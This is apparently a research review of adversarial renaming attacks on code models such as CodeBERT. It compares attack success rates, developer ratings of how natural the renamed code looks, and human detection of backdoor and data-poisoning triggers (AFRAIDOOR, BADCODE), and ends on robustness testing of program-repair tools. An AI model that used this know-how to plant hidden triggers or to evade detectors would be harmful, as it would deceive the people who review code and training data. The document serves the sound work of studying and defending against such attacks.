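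The choice of search mattered at least as much. With ALERT's type of name in both cases, switching from MHM's search to the genetic algorithm raised the average success rate from 38.0% to 49.3%. Several combinations of the genetic algorithm with a second search reached between 56% and 57%, more than any single search achieved with random strings.

The third type of name had an even higher average success rate, at 51.0% under greedy search and 53.5% under the genetic algorithm. However, each variable had 90 candidates instead of 30, and developers flagged these names as abnormal more often than names of ALERT's type, so the result doesn't show that attacks can use natural names without becoming less successful.

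Wen and colleagues' figures may also underestimate how successful attacks with random strings can be. Under greedy search, these attacks made only about a quarter as many queries as those with similar names. Succeeding sooner would explain some of the difference, but they may also have had fewer names to try.

In clone detection, random strings succeeded much less often than random real names. With MHM's search, random strings succeeded on only 3.7% of programs. Du and colleagues' version of MHM, which draws on real names, succeeded on between 44% and 47% on the same task, with a dataset of the same origin and size. A real name from an unrelated program suggests something about what the code does, which a clone detector may take as evidence for or against a match, while a string such as "IXSfZ" suggests nothing. The difference also counts against unfamiliarity as a general explanation of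 MHM's success, since the least familiar names succeeded least often on this task. The shortage of queries does not explain the difference, because under the genetic algorithm the two types of name used similar numbers of queries on clone detection (about 91,000 and 98,000), and random strings still succeeded only a third as often.

For real names, a comparison across papers suggests a larger loss, of more than half. In clone detection with CodeBERT, MHM succeeded on 47.13% of programs in Du and colleagues' tests with unrestricted names. When limited to ALERT's pool of names, it succeeded on 20.05% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 22.71% in Wen and colleagues'. But ALERT's own success rate, on the same model and dataset, was 27.79% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 14.48% in Du and colleagues', so differences between laboratories' set-ups can change success by almost as large a proportion.

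The evidence therefore suggests that, on tasks other than clone detection, attack success falls moderately, by perhaps 5 to 15 points, when attacks use similar names instead of meaningless strings. The drop is probably larger when similar names replace unrelated real names, but none of these studies tests this directly by using the same search for both. All the rates count every success, including those with names that a developer or a judge model would reject. Morris and colleagues set their limits on synonyms by asking people which ones they would accept, but no one did this for ALERT's limit of 30 names.

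### One attack and two vulnerability datasets

ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection was 53.62% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 4.23% in Du and colleagues'. Both teams let ALERT keep 30 candidates per variable, but they used different data, so the models they attacked differed in quality.

Yang and colleagues used real C functions from FFmpeg and Qemu. CodeBERT classified 63.76% of these correctly, which is not far above guessing between two possible answers. Du and colleagues used the OWASP test cases, of which CodeBERT classified 98.70% correctly. Attack success rates exclude programs that the model misclassified before the attack, so CodeBERT's many errors on the C functions do not count directly. They still matter indirectly, because a model that is often wrong tends to be unsure even when it is right.

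Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.55. A new name that lowers this by 0.06 flips the answer. If the probability is 0.99, the name has to lower it by almost 0.5. These figures are invented, as neither study reports the confidence of its victim models. ALERT's pool is likely to contain a name that flips the first prediction, but it may not contain one that flips the second.

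The gap between the two results looks even wider when they are expressed as accuracy after the attack. On the FFmpeg and Qemu functions, accuracy would fall from 63.76% to about 30%, worse than a coin toss. On OWASP, it would fall from 98.70% to about 94.5%. The attack success rate of 54% was on the FFmpeg and Qemu functions, where the tool was of limited use even before the attack because it was wrong about more than a third of them.

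Despite its high accuracy, CodeBERT was vulnerable to unrestricted names. On the OWASP programs, MHM succeeded 57.12% of the time, compared with 4.23% for ALERT. On the FFmpeg and Qemu data, however, Wen and colleagues found that random strings beat similar names by only six to eight points. A plausible explanation is that restricting names reduces attack success only slightly against a weak model, whose predictions almost any change can alter, but greatly against a confident one, whose predictions change only when a name is badly out of place.

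Accuracy alone does not explain the differences in attack success. PLBART was the most accurate of the three models on OWASP, at 99.52%, yet ALERT succeeded against it on 17.28% of programs, about four times as often as against CodeBERT. The datasets also differ in programming language and origin. Test cases written to a pattern may contain clues to the answer that renaming cannot remove, which would help explain why ALERT succeeded on less than 1% of the Juliet programs against each of the three models.

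### Success rates in 2026

The most recent figures for this class of models, which are small by current standards and fine-tuned for a single task, come from Duan and colleagues, who tested the Strike attack on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. On average, Strike succeeded on 35.50% of programs in clone detection, 73.51% in summarization and 98.54% in vulnerability detection. In the same tests, ALERT succeeded on 17.85% in clone detection, 48.44% in summarization and between 50% and 76% in vulnerability detection, depending on the model.

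Strike edits a program's structure before renaming anything, so its overall success rates reflect both kinds of change. When Duan and colleagues switched off the structural edits, the average success rate over the three tasks fell from 76.95% to 63.04% for CodeBERT, from 65.86% to 53.23% for CodeGPT and from 64.74% to 48.38% for CodeT5. Structural edits without renaming succeeded on only 29% to 38% of programs, so the models were more vulnerable to renaming than to structural edits, at least under Strike's loose constraint on names.

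The 98.54% success rate for vulnerability detection needs the same caution as ALERT's 53.62%, because the attacked models were right only 64% to 65% of the time. Strike flipped almost every correct answer, whether "vulnerable" or "clean", which suggests that the models had little firm basis for either. Results on two newer models were similar. On Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, Alibaba's code model, Strike succeeded on 99.96% of the programs that the model had classified correctly, but those were only 61.86% of the total.

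There is also some doubt about which dataset this was. Duan and colleagues identify it as the C part of Juliet, but they report the same numbers of training, validation and test functions, and the same CodeBERT accuracy to two decimal places, as Yang and colleagues report for FFmpeg and Qemu. If the programs do come from Juliet, the results are very hard to reconcile with those of Du and colleagues on the Java part, where ALERT almost always failed.

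Duan and colleagues took more care than most to confirm that the changed programs behaved as before. They compiled and ran the original and changed versions of about 88% of the eligible vulnerability cases. Counting only attacks that left the outcome of the run unchanged, the success rate on those cases was still between 96.35% and 97.62%.

The ranking of attacks varies between papers. ALERT, RNNS, BeamAttack and Strike each came first in the paper that introduced them. Du and colleagues, who introduced BeamAttack, found that it beat ALERT. In Duan and colleagues' tests, however, BeamAttack averaged 14.16% on clone detection, below ALERT's 17.85%, and it also did worse than ALERT on summarization.

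Strike's results on clone detection are the more informative ones because the victim models were more than 96% accurate on that task. Strike caused errors on about a third of the programs they had classified correctly, twice as many as ALERT, but Strike had the advantage of also using structural edits.

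## How developers rated renamed code

Attack success rates do not measure whether a programmer would accept the new names, so several research teams have asked programmers to score the names. Other teams mixed altered programs with ordinary ones and asked people to find the altered ones. When randomly chosen names were highlighted, raters called them unnatural, but people asked to find renamed code themselves mostly did badly.

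### Ratings of ALERT and MHM

To see whether people find ALERT's names natural, Yang and colleagues recruited four programmers from outside the team, each with a computer science degree and at least four years' experience. For each of 100 C functions from FFmpeg and Qemu, the programmers saw three pairs, each showing the original next to a version changed by one attack, with the changed names highlighted. They did not know which attack had produced which version. They rated their agreement that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

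ALERT's examples averaged 3.95. For MHM, which picks names at random, the paper gives an average of 2.18 in its introduction and 1.86 in its results, and does not explain the difference. Both figures are well below the midpoint of 3, and all four raters scored MHM lower than ALERT.

The third attack, MHM-NS, combines MHM's search with ALERT's pool of names. It scored only slightly below ALERT. MHM and MHM-NS search the same way, so the names must account for the rise from about 2 to nearly 4.

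The functions were not typical, because Yang and colleagues used only those with at most 200 tokens where all three attacks had succeeded and had renamed at least one of the same variables. Only 196 functions qualified, and the researchers drew 100 at random. They call this sample statistically representative, which is true of the 196 functions but doesn't show how well the four raters represent programmers.

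### Ratings in later studies

Tian and colleagues reused this design for CODA, which changes structure as well as names. They sampled ten programs for each of 15 combinations of model and task, and paired each program with the versions produced by CODA, ALERT and CARROT, for a total of 450 pairs. Four programmers with at least five years' experience rated the pairs. CODA and ALERT both scored about 4.50, and CARROT scored 2.94. CARROT inserts dead code (statements that have no effect on the result) as well as renaming identifiers, so its low score may have little to do with names.

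ALERT scored 3.95 in one study and about 4.50 in the other, although the question was essentially the same. The raters were different, and most of the programs came from other datasets. Since the same attack's score differed by half a point, scores from different studies can't be compared closely. For example, CODA's 4.50 is not evidence that its names look more natural than the ALERT names that scored 3.95.

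Duan and colleagues ran the largest rating study, for the Strike attack. Twelve evaluators, each with at least a master's degree in computer science and more than five years' experience, rated all 330 pairs of original and changed code. The pairs covered five attacks on clone detection and three each on vulnerability detection and summarization. The evaluators gave one score for how natural the changes looked in context and another for how similar the changed program was to the original. Duan and colleagues plot the scores instead of listing the averages, and describe Strike's naturalness scores as concentrated near the top of the scale and its similarity scores as comparable to those of ALERT and BeamAttack.

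These scores are only partly about names. Strike tries structural edits first, and judging by its success rates with renaming switched off, roughly half of its successes need no new names. In those cases the evaluators rated inserted lines, rewritten loops or reordered statements.

CODA scored lower on both questions, although Tian and colleagues' raters had put it level with ALERT. Duan and colleagues suggest that CODA disrupts a program's flow and indentation by inserting blocks from other programs. But Tian and colleagues describe CODA as rewriting structures already in the program, so the disagreement between the two groups of raters remains unexplained.

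ALERT also scored lower than CoTR-A, the attack introduced in *Assessing and Improving Syntactic Adversarial Robustness of Pre-trained Models for Code Translation* (2023). Five graduate students with three to five years' experience in Java and Python compared these two attacks and a third, RADAR, on programs that all three could attack. They scored informativeness and readability separately, without knowing which attack had produced which version, and CoTR-A scored highest on both. In all four studies, the team's own attack finished at or near the top. The raters did not know whose attack they were judging, so favoritism is an unlikely cause, but each team chose the question, the programs and the rival attacks.

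ACCENT has no developer ratings of its renamed code. In the human evaluation that Zhou and colleagues ran, six graduate students rated the fluency of English comments that models had written. Zhou and colleagues' best model averaged about 4.5 on this measure, which they called "naturalness". For the code itself, they offer examples and their own opinion that the changes are slight. In one example, ACCENT renames a method from "bytes" to "toBytes", which is arguably an improvement. In another, "deleteInstance" becomes "deleteInstances", although the method deletes only one instance.

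### How the design of a study affects its scores

The raters in Yang and colleagues' study, and in Tian and colleagues', saw the original code and had the changes highlighted for them. The highlighting probably lowered the scores for odd names, some of which a busy reviewer would have missed. Seeing the original probably raised the scores for vague names, because someone who has just read "buffer" knows what "queue" stands for, while a reviewer of newly submitted code sees only "queue" and has to work it out.

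The raters also saw every attack's version of the same function. A name like "qmp_async_cmd_handler" can make almost any alternative look reasonable, so including MHM may have given ALERT a higher average than it would have received if rated alone.

The statement raters scored also combines two qualities, looking natural and keeping the meaning. MHM draws on names from real programs, so its average of about 2 may reflect lost meaning more than odd-looking names. The combination suits ALERT, which selects names for both fit and similarity. Mu and colleagues likewise use a judge model (a language model that scores code) to produce one combined score.

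Even "natural" has more than one meaning. Researchers showed ten people examples of rewrites from *NatGVD* (2025), an attack that changes code structure instead of names, and asked whether the code seemed natural. All ten said it did, but for two of the rewrites, four of them added that they had seen others write such code and would not write it themselves. A reviewer might accept code because somebody writes that way, while a naturalness constraint in an attack is usually meant to enforce something closer to the stronger standard, that the reviewer would write it too.

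The choice of programs probably raised the scores in Yang and colleagues' study. Short functions have few variables, so an attack has few chances to introduce a bad name. Functions on which all three attacks succeed are also likely to be easy targets. ALERT stops at its first success, so it may need only one new name on an easy target but several on a harder one. Rating only successful attacks makes sense if the question is whether successful attacks look natural. But requiring all three to succeed on the same function leaves out those on which only one or two work. Tian and colleagues describe no length limit, and they say only that they sampled "a generated example" for each program, so it is unclear whether every example had fooled the model.

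The average also doesn't show how many names were bad. An average of 3.95 could come from nearly every score being a 4, or from about 74% of the scores being 5 and 26% being 1. In the second case, about a quarter of the attempts would contain a name that looks plainly wrong, which matters greatly to an attacker whose code has to pass review. Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of its successes that developers accept would give a more realistic measure of the threat, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues report that share.

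With only four raters, one person who scores everything a point higher or lower than the others moves the average by a quarter of a point. That matters little for the gap of about two points between ALERT and MHM, but it matters a lot for smaller gaps, such as the one between ALERT and MHM-NS.

A measure of agreement would show how far the raters differed, but Yang and colleagues and Tian and colleagues report only each rater's average. These averages put the attacks in much the same order, which doesn't reveal whether the raters objected to the same names. Duan and colleagues do report agreement, using Krippendorff's alpha:

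α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Duan and colleagues obtained 0.679, which is within the range (0.667 to 0.8) that Krippendorff's guideline says supports only tentative conclusions. They give a single figure for both questions, so it is unclear whether the evaluators agreed as well on naturalness as on similarity.

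Developers may not agree on how natural a piece of code looks. *ReCode* (2022), a benchmark that tests how well code-writing models cope with altered prompts, recruited software engineers through a strict coding interview, defined each level of the rating scale and held practice rounds before the real ratings. The engineers' scores still differed, especially on naturalness, because "people have different preferences for code".

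The most serious gap in the three studies, by Yang, Tian, Duan and their colleagues, is the lack of unchanged code as a control. Programmers often dislike names that other programmers chose, so original names would not all score 5. ALERT's 3.95 would be close to the best possible result if original names averaged 4.1, but would look much weaker if they averaged 4.9. Unchanged code is an awkward control in this design because raters would notice that the two programs were identical, and a name obviously preserves its own meaning. A better control might be a name that a second programmer had picked for the same variable, shown under the same conditions as the attacks' names.

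### Looking for altered code without help

Detection studies include a control, because participants have to separate altered programs from unaltered ones. Most detection studies that involve renaming come from research on backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters part of a model's training data so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a hidden signal is present. The signal can be a renamed identifier or an inserted statement, and the attacker wants it to go unnoticed by anyone who inspects the training data.

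For *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three software engineers with at least four years of Python experience searched three sets of 375 functions for altered ones. By design, about 5% of the functions in each set were altered. The altered functions had renamed identifiers in one set, the same useless statement inserted each time in another, and useless statements that varied in the third. The engineers knew what data poisoning was but not what kind of change to look for.

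On average, the three engineers found 4.45% of the renamed functions in 126 minutes. They found 100% of the functions with the repeated statement in 44 minutes, and 88.89% of those with varying statements in 67 minutes. Their individual detection rates for renaming were 0%, 6.67% and 6.67%, which fits a set of 15 altered functions where one engineer found none and the other two found one each.

The paper also reports "false positive rates" of 95% to 100% for renaming and defines them as the share of normal functions that the engineers wrongly flagged. By that definition, the engineers would have flagged almost the entire set. The figures make more sense as the share of flagged functions that were normal. For an engineer with one correct find, a rate of 95% then implies 20 flagged functions, 19 of them normal. Picking 20 functions at random from a set of 375 with 15 altered would yield 0.8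 correct finds on average, so this engineer did about as well as chance.

This result is surprising because AFRAIDOOR, the attack that renamed the code, chooses names for their effect on a model and has no rule about how they look. One engineer said he ended up flagging functions "with messy code". Ordinary Python functions evidently contain enough clumsy names and untidy logic to make the altered functions hard to spot. This also suggests that original names would score well below 5 in a rating study.

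The comparison with inserted statements is not entirely fair, since repetition made the inserted statement easier to find. One engineer noticed the same exception-handling statement three times, then used his editor's search function to find the rest. A search could not help with renamed identifiers, which differ from one function to the next. A single inserted statement in a single program might be harder to notice. The paper also describes the differences in time as statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.01. But with three engineers per condition, an exact two-sided rank-sum test (the kind of test the paper names) cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

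The result also does not show that the engineers would have approved AFRAIDOOR's names in a code review. They were looking for sabotage and had about 20 seconds per function, whereas a code reviewer can ask for a better name without suspecting sabotage. The engineers may have thought many of the names were poor but had no reason to single them out, because many of the unaltered functions had names that were no better.

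Six computer science undergraduates did somewhat better in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023). They looked at code from two attacks. The new one, BADCODE, adds a short word to the name of a function or variable, and the older one inserts logging code. For each attack, the students looked at 100 pieces of code, 25 of them altered. The researchers first taught three students about backdoors in images and the other three about backdoors in text, and each group decided by majority vote.

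The study reports F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flagged items that really were altered) and recall R (the share of altered items that people flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The figures imply that, in one condition, the group trained on images flagged 21 pieces of code, including 8 of the 25 altered ones. This gives a precision of 8/21 = 0.38, a recall of 8/25 = 0.32 and an F1 score of 0.35. F1 scores for changed names ranged from 0.35 to 0.46, compared with 0.87 and 0.98 for inserted code.

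The paper's conclusion that people can hardly recognize BADCODE's changes is a little too strong. Flagging at random would give a precision of about 0.25, and the group trained on text reached 0.48 and 0.55. In the better case, these students seem to have flagged 18 items, of which 10 were altered, where chance would give four or five. They still missed at least 60% of the changed names, and they disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was about 0.2 for changed names and between 0.41 and 0.70 for inserted code.

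A larger study seems to contradict the finding that engineers almost never notice AFRAIDOOR's names. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), 20 people with computer science backgrounds tried to spot programs altered by nine attacks. Their F1 scores were 0.56 to 0.69 for AFRAIDOOR, 0.46 to 0.61 for names with a short word added, and 0.84 to 0.92 for dead code.

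Much of the apparent conflict comes from the share of altered programs in each set. The 2025 study used a "balanced" sample. If this means that half of the programs were altered, a person who flagged every program would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Flagging every function in a set where 4% were altered would give an F1 score of only 0.08. The table compares the three studies on this basis. The values for the three engineers are calculated from their reported rates, taking the false positive rate to be the share of flagged functions that were normal.

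| Who searched | Share altered | F1, changed names | F1, inserted code | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three engineers | about 4% | 0 to 0.06 | 0.79 to 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Six students, voting in threes | 25% | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Twenty participants | 50%, if "balanced" means half | 0.46 to 0.69 | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.67 |

In all three studies, the F1 scores for changed names are close to or below what flagging everything would get, while those for inserted code are far above it. A score near that level doesn't prove that people were guessing, as the students' precision shows. But the 20 participants' results are consistent with very weak detection and give little reason to think AFRAIDOOR's names are easy to spot.

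*Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) describes an older, simpler experiment. The attack disguises who wrote a program, mostly by changing stylistic features such as loops, type declarations and output commands. Each of 15 participants received nine solutions to the same programming-contest problem, all by different authors. Three were unmodified reference examples. Participants had to sort the other six into original and modified, knowing that three of these were modified. The study does not report how long they took.

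The developers sorted 60% of the files correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points, so the average was slightly less than two standard errors above chance. The five professionals averaged 60.0% and the four undergraduates 66.7%, so there was no sign that experience helped, but the groups are too small to rule it out. Several participants mistook unused type definitions or inconsistent use of operators for signs of tampering, but these were in the original code.

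## How developers judged other rewrites, and what that did to robustness results

In the studies above, developers rated names generated by attacks. Other developers have judged rewrites made by fixed rules, which don't target a particular model. In *Evaluating Program Repair with Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected over a thousand such judgements, then checked how much their robustness results depended on rewrites that people found unnatural.

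Le-Cong and colleagues studied neural program repair, in which a model receives a method with a known bug and proposes a patch. Researchers usually test repair tools on Defects4J, a collection of 835 real bugs from Java projects. Adding new bugs takes a lot of manual work, so some researchers rewrite the existing buggy code without changing what it does and check whether the tools can still fix it. One earlier team found that well-known tools failed on rewritten versions of 20% to 35% of the bugs they could otherwise repair. Le-Cong and colleagues suspected that some of these failures involved code nobody would write.

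### What senior developers meant by "natural"

The researchers first interviewed four senior developers with 6 to 22 years of experience. Three of the four were unsure what "naturalness" meant when asked to assess example rewrites. This is a concern for any rating study that uses the word without defining it, although names may be easier to judge than restructured loops.

In interviews of about 25 minutes each, the researchers asked interviewees which properties make a rewrite natural. They also asked each person to confirm properties that earlier ones had mentioned, which probably made the answers more alike. They settled on readability and coding conventions as the two criteria. Renaming the Java parameter `val1` to `L` fails both, since `L` is less descriptive than `val1` and Java variables normally start with a lower-case letter.

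Yang and colleagues' statement directly covered whether a new name keeps the old meaning, but neither of these criteria does. A misleading name such as `min` for a maximum is easy to read and follows all the conventions for the form of names, so it fails only if the rater considers a misleading name less readable.

### Verdicts on about 1,100 rewrites

Ten developers then judged rewrites of real bugs, with five judging each rewrite. The rewrites came from 18 operators, which are mechanical rules such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A rewrite counted as natural or unnatural if at least four of the five developers agreed on that label. The researchers classed three-to-two splits as "likely natural" or "likely unnatural" and kept them separate as disputed cases.

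The study exists in two versions with different totals, though the difference hardly affects the results. The earlier version has 1,178 rewrites of 225 bugs, and developers judged 58.8% of the rewrites natural and 19.3% unnatural. The revised version's tables list 1,098 rewrites of 220 bugs, with 58.4% judged natural and 19.5% unnatural, but its conclusion still gives the old figures.

One example in the earlier version suggests why some rewrites may have dropped out. The original loop moves through a text until it reaches a space or a line break. The rewrite computes the loop's conditions once, before the loop starts, and stores them in the variables `current`, `tmp`, `result` and `b`. All the raters called this unnatural. It also breaks the program, because the stored values never change and the loop never stops once it starts. The revised version describes running the Defects4J tests on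 the rewritten programs to check that they behave as before, which should catch such cases.

The table gives the revised counts. Some of the entries for expressions and statements follow from the published totals.

| What the rewrite changes | Rewrites | Natural | Unnatural | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 854 | 521 (61.0%) | 136 (15.9%) | 197 (23.1%) |
| Expressions | 140 | 94 (67.1%) | 10 (7.1%) | 36 (25.7%) |
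| Statements | 104 | 26 (25.0%) | 68 (65.4%) | 10 (9.6%) |
| All | 1,098 | 641 (58.4%) | 214 (19.5%) | 243 (22.1%) |

Sixteen of the 18 operators restructure expressions or statements, but they work only on code of the right form. Renaming accounts for more than three-quarters of the rewrites because almost any bug involves a variable. One renaming operator uses names predicted by CodeBERT for masked tokens, as ALERT does. In a method that computes a greatest common divisor, it changed `v` to `V`, which breaks the Java naming convention. Evidently, developers may not accept a name even if a language model predicts it from the context.

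Requiring four raters to agree keeps the unnatural share low. Of the 243 disputed rewrites, 227 leaned towards unnatural and 16 towards natural, so a simple majority vote would have labelled 40% of all rewrites unnatural. These counts appear to be correct despite the lopsided split, because using them to recalculate Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, gives the published value of 0.32, while swapping 227 and 16 gives 0.27.

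Even with shared criteria, the raters reached only fair agreement (kappa 0.32) and were unanimous on just 33% of the rewrites. They also worked quickly, each judging roughly 550 rewrites at about 15 seconds per renaming and 18 per statement rewrite.

### Natural robustness testing

Le-Cong and colleagues propose natural robustness testing, which uses only the rewrites that people judged natural. They argue that repairing a weakness is wasted effort if the tool fails only on code that hardly ever occurs, and they call such failures false alarms. Because human judging is expensive, they devised an automatic metric.

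They tested seven repair tools and gave each one the bug's location. They classed each patch as wrong, plausible (it passed the tests, but people judged it incorrect) or correct. They counted a prediction change whenever a rewrite changed the result's category, in either direction.

Natural rewrites caused 52.4% of the prediction changes, unnatural ones 24.6% and disputed ones the rest. Le-Cong and colleagues stress how low the first figure is, but natural rewrites made up only 58.4% of all rewrites. Dividing each group's share of the changes by its share of the rewrites gives 0.90 for natural rewrites and 1.26 for unnatural ones, so an unnatural rewrite was about 1.4 times as likely to change a prediction as a natural one. The kind of rewrite may explain part of this gap. Raters mostly disliked changes to statements, and these tended to change the tools' predictions more often even when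 raters found them natural.

The tools' weakness thus remains when the unnatural rewrites are removed. The next table shows the results for natural rewrites only, which were available for 204 bugs. If a tool correctly repaired three of a bug's five rewritten versions, the bug counted as 0.6 of a repair.

| Tool | Bugs with a prediction change | Correct repairs, original code | Correct repairs, natural rewrites | Relative loss |
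|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairLLama | 29.4% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 18.6% |
| RewardRepair | 23.0% | 19.6% | 15.2% | 22.4% |
| Incoder | 21.1% | 16.2% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Recoder | 13.7% | 15.7% | 14.7% | 6.4% |
| SelfAPR | 21.6% | 14.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| AlphaRepair | 16.2% | 13.7% | 12.3% | 10.2% |
| SequenceR | 8.8% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 22.4% |

Natural rewrites changed the result for between 8.8% and 29.4% of bugs. These figures are higher than the chance that any one rewrite changes the result, because each bug had about three natural rewrites and was counted if any of them did. The earlier version of the study, which covered five of the tools, counted rewrites instead of bugs and found that 6.8% to 15.3% of the rewrites changed the result.

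A tool with a low rate of change is not necessarily robust. SequenceR has the lowest rate, but it repairs few bugs, so it has few correct repairs to lose, and it still lost over a fifth of them. Some changes were improvements. Incoder correctly fixed one bug only after the variable `ctxt` was renamed `context`, possibly because the full word is closer to the names in its training data.

Renaming alone had a smaller effect. Natural renamings changed the result for 7.3% to 22.4% of the 192 bugs that had any, depending on the tool. Natural changes to expressions did so for 9.8% to 37.7% of 61 bugs.

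Excluding the unnatural rewrites reduced the measured losses much more for some tools than for others. In Le-Cong and colleagues' comparison, the loss in correct repairs fell from 14.0% to 6.5% for Recoder and from 9.0% to 1.5% for Incoder, but only from 23.2% to 23.1% for RepairLLama. This comparison seems to divide by the repair rate after rewriting instead of before, so its figures do not quite match the table. The tool that lost the largest share of its plausible repairs also changed, from SelfAPR when all rewrites counted to SequenceR when only natural ones did.

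The tools ranked mostly the same by correct repairs on the original code and the natural rewrites. On the rewrites, AlphaRepair overtook SelfAPR, and Incoder went from 3.4 percentage points behind RewardRepair to 0.7 points ahead. (The paper's text attributes these two figures to SelfAPR, but they match RewardRepair in its table.) Incoder's lead amounts to between one and two of the 204 bugs, so the new order is uncertain.

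These results do not apply directly to attacks, which search for variations that change a tool's output, whereas natural robustness testing measures how often ordinary variation does so. Le-Cong and colleagues did no such search, yet 19.5% of their rewrites were unnatural, as were 24.6% of those that changed a result. An attack that tries many names per variable and keeps the most damaging would probably raise the unnatural share further, unless its candidate pool excludes unnatural names.

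### Unchanged code as a control

Le-Cong and colleagues' raters compared each rewrite with its original. In the human evaluation for *ReCode*, the benchmark for code-writing models, five raters instead judged how natural each of 300 shuffled samples was. Half the samples were unchanged, which provides a control that the ratings of adversarial names lack. The samples came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Raters gave each sample 0 for not natural, 0.5 for possible but rare, or 1 for natural.

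Unchanged samples averaged 0.92, so even ordinary code does not get full marks. Changed samples averaged 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP. On a scale from 1 to 5, 0.92 would be about 4.7, well above ALERT's 3.95. This comparison is rough because the scales, raters and programs all differ.

Most of the drop came from typing errors and random capitals, such as "finf_char_long" or "finD_chaR_long" for "find_char_long". The researchers kept random capitals in the benchmark at a rate that most raters scored 0.5, so they knowingly included code that is possible but rare.

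Five raters also compared 150 changed samples with their originals. For 90% of the pairs, a majority said the change preserved the meaning exactly. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 for meaning but only 0.36 for the naturalness of changed samples, close to the 0.32 in the repair study. This difference in agreement is another reason to ask about meaning and naturalness separately.

The average ratings are weak evidence about renamed variables because they pool more than 30 kinds of change. *ReCode* renames variables in three ways, using a CodeBERT prediction, the placeholder "VAR_0" or a random string such as "z5". Its designers consider all three plausible, but names like "z5" could score badly without moving the average much.

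The robustness results also pool good and bad changes. CodeGen-16B, a code-writing model from 2022, solved 30.5% of the HumanEval problems with the original function names, but only 21.3% when it had to succeed with every altered version of the name. Those versions included both the ordinary switch from "find_char_long" to "findCharLong" and the typing errors that raters disliked. Nobody repeated the test without the changes that scored badly, although Le-Cong and colleagues did this for program repair.

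### Approving a rule and approving its output

*NatGVD* attacks vulnerability detectors that convert code into a graph of its structure and of how control and data flow through it. Renaming barely alters such a graph, so the attack restructures code by splitting assignments, converting loops, or negating, splitting and reordering conditions. The ten people who accepted all its rules included six with more than ten years of software development experience and four who had worked as professional developers. They saw only the rules, each with an example a few lines long, and did not rate complete functions produced by the attack.

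For example, the rule for negating a condition reverses the test in an `if` statement and swaps the two branches. Participants saw an example in which each branch was a single line, and the result looks ordinary. Le-Cong and colleagues applied the same rule to a real bug whose `if` statement had three cases. The rewrite moved two of the cases into a nested block under a negated condition, and four of the five raters said that it made the code harder to read.

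This rule also accounted for much of the attack's success in *NatGVD*. When it was applied at one place, a detector called ReGVD missed 29.9% of the vulnerable functions it had caught before, while no other rule applied once exceeded 7%. The user study does not show how many of those functions looked like the tidy example and how many looked like the nested one.

Changes also accumulate, because splitting a condition can duplicate the whole block that depends on it, and the attack may combine several rules. *NatGVD* reports that its rewriting roughly doubled the number of lines on average and more than doubled the number of separate paths through the code. The attack evaded the four graph-based detectors for 7.3% to 39.3% of functions when it applied one rule at one place, and for 13.5% to 53.0% when it could combine rules and places. The participants judged one small change at a time, so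 their approval fits the lower range better.

For some rules, it may be enough that developers approve of the rule in general. Changing `a < b` to `b > a` gives much the same result wherever it happens, and Le-Cong and colleagues' raters found only 10 of 140 expression rewrites unnatural. By contrast, every developer would accept that variables sometimes get renamed but could still object to a particular name, such as `V` or `context`, so people have to judge the names themselves.

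They also have to judge all the names in a program together. In the examples Le-Cong and colleagues show, each renaming changes one variable, and 61% of renamings counted as natural. If an attack renamed three variables, each with a 61% chance of counting as natural, and the verdicts were independent, all three would pass in about 23% of programs (0.61³). Successful attacks by RNNS and ALERT renamed more than three variables on average. The true share could be higher, since a careful attack may choose better names than these operators did, and a rater who accepts one name in a program may be more likely to accept the next.

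## Automatic scores of naturalness and their verdict on successful attacks

In Du and colleagues' tests of clone detection, ALERT sent CodeBERT about 2,260 queries per program, far too many for a developer to check. Attacks rely instead on automatic scores such as embedding similarity. To judge the results, researchers have also used surprisal and, more recently, large language models. Several studies have compared these scores with developers' judgments.

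### Embedding similarity and developers' judgments

For *IdBench*, Wainakh, Rauf and Pradel (2019) collected ratings of identifiers from 500 developers. About half were volunteers, and the rest were paid through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The developers saw pairs of names from real JavaScript code and rated how related the two names were and how similar, defined as whether one could substitute for the other. In a second survey, they saw a few lines of code with a name blanked out and picked whichever of two names fitted better. A pair scored highly on this test if developers picked both names about equally often.

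All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Pair of names | Similar | Similar in context | Related |
|---|---|---|---|
| substr, substring | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| count, total | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| setMinutes, setSeconds | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| events, rchecked | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| rows, columns | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Developers saw "rows" and "columns" as closely related, but hardly any thought that one could replace the other. Natural-looking names in an attack must be able to replace the originals, so the relevant judgment is similarity rather than relatedness.

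To test a computed score, Wainakh and colleagues ranked the pairs by that score and by the developers' ratings. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. FastText, which CODA and Strike use to compare names, was the best of five embeddings. One of its two variants reached 0.74 for relatedness but only 0.35 to 0.38 for similarity. Comparing the names letter by letter, without any learning, did nearly as well on similarity, at up to 0.32. The developers agreed only moderately about similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.62, but the embeddings still had plenty of room to improve.

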